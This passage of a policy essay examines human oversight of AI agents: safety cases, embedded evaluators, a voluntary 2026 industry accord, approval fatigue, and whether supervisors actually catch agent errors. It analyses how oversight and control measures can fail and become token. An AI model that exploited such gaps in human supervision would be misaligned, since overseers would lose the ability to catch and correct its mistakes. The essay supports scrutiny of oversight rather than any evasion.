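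Several kinds of institutional oversight could fill that gap. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs would include tests of how people perform with the system, a history of incidents, a list of remaining risks, enough access for auditors, and failure thresholds at which the organisation must stop a release. A safety case like this answers Green's critique because the organisation has to show that its supervisors catch errors. Merely stating that a person approves all high-risk actions would repeat the original mistake.

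Outside evaluators could check such claims from inside the companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to it and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see logs and test results that no user sees, but they would face the conflict of interest that Laux sees in auditors. Whether they add protection will depend on who pays them, what they may publish and whether they can delay a release. Without the power to publish or delay a release, they would be much like an officer who may read the file but not change the decision.

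President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. These measures are sensible, but the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. If lawmakers postponed binding rules because of it, the accord would give false assurance about the industry, as Green says a human reviewer does about a bad algorithm. It would help if the auditors had to publish how often the people supervising each company's agents catch planted errors.

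*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the critique more seriously. It identifies approval fatigue as a problem and describes alternatives to a simple yes or no, such as reviewing plans before the agent acts, changing a proposed action, and having the agent flag what cannot be undone. Amazon's system for building agents, for example, lets a developer either ask the user to confirm an action or hand the action back for a person to alter. The document sets research priorities and places no duties on anyone. It also says that oversight "shifts in form, rather than disappears" as users gain experience, but it bases this on Anthropic's own figures, which show that experienced users interrupt more often, not that they catch more of the agent's mistakes.

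Those figures also support Anthropic's argument that governments should not require people to approve every action. It says this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that governments should look instead at whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. The company gains from fewer interruptions, but it has the strongest available evidence about approving every action, and critics such as Mitchell and colleagues would agree with much of its argument. The alternative needs the same scrutiny, because a law that required only that someone be able to intervene could be satisfied by a stop button that nobody presses. A regulator would still have to test whether the people watching notice when something goes wrong.
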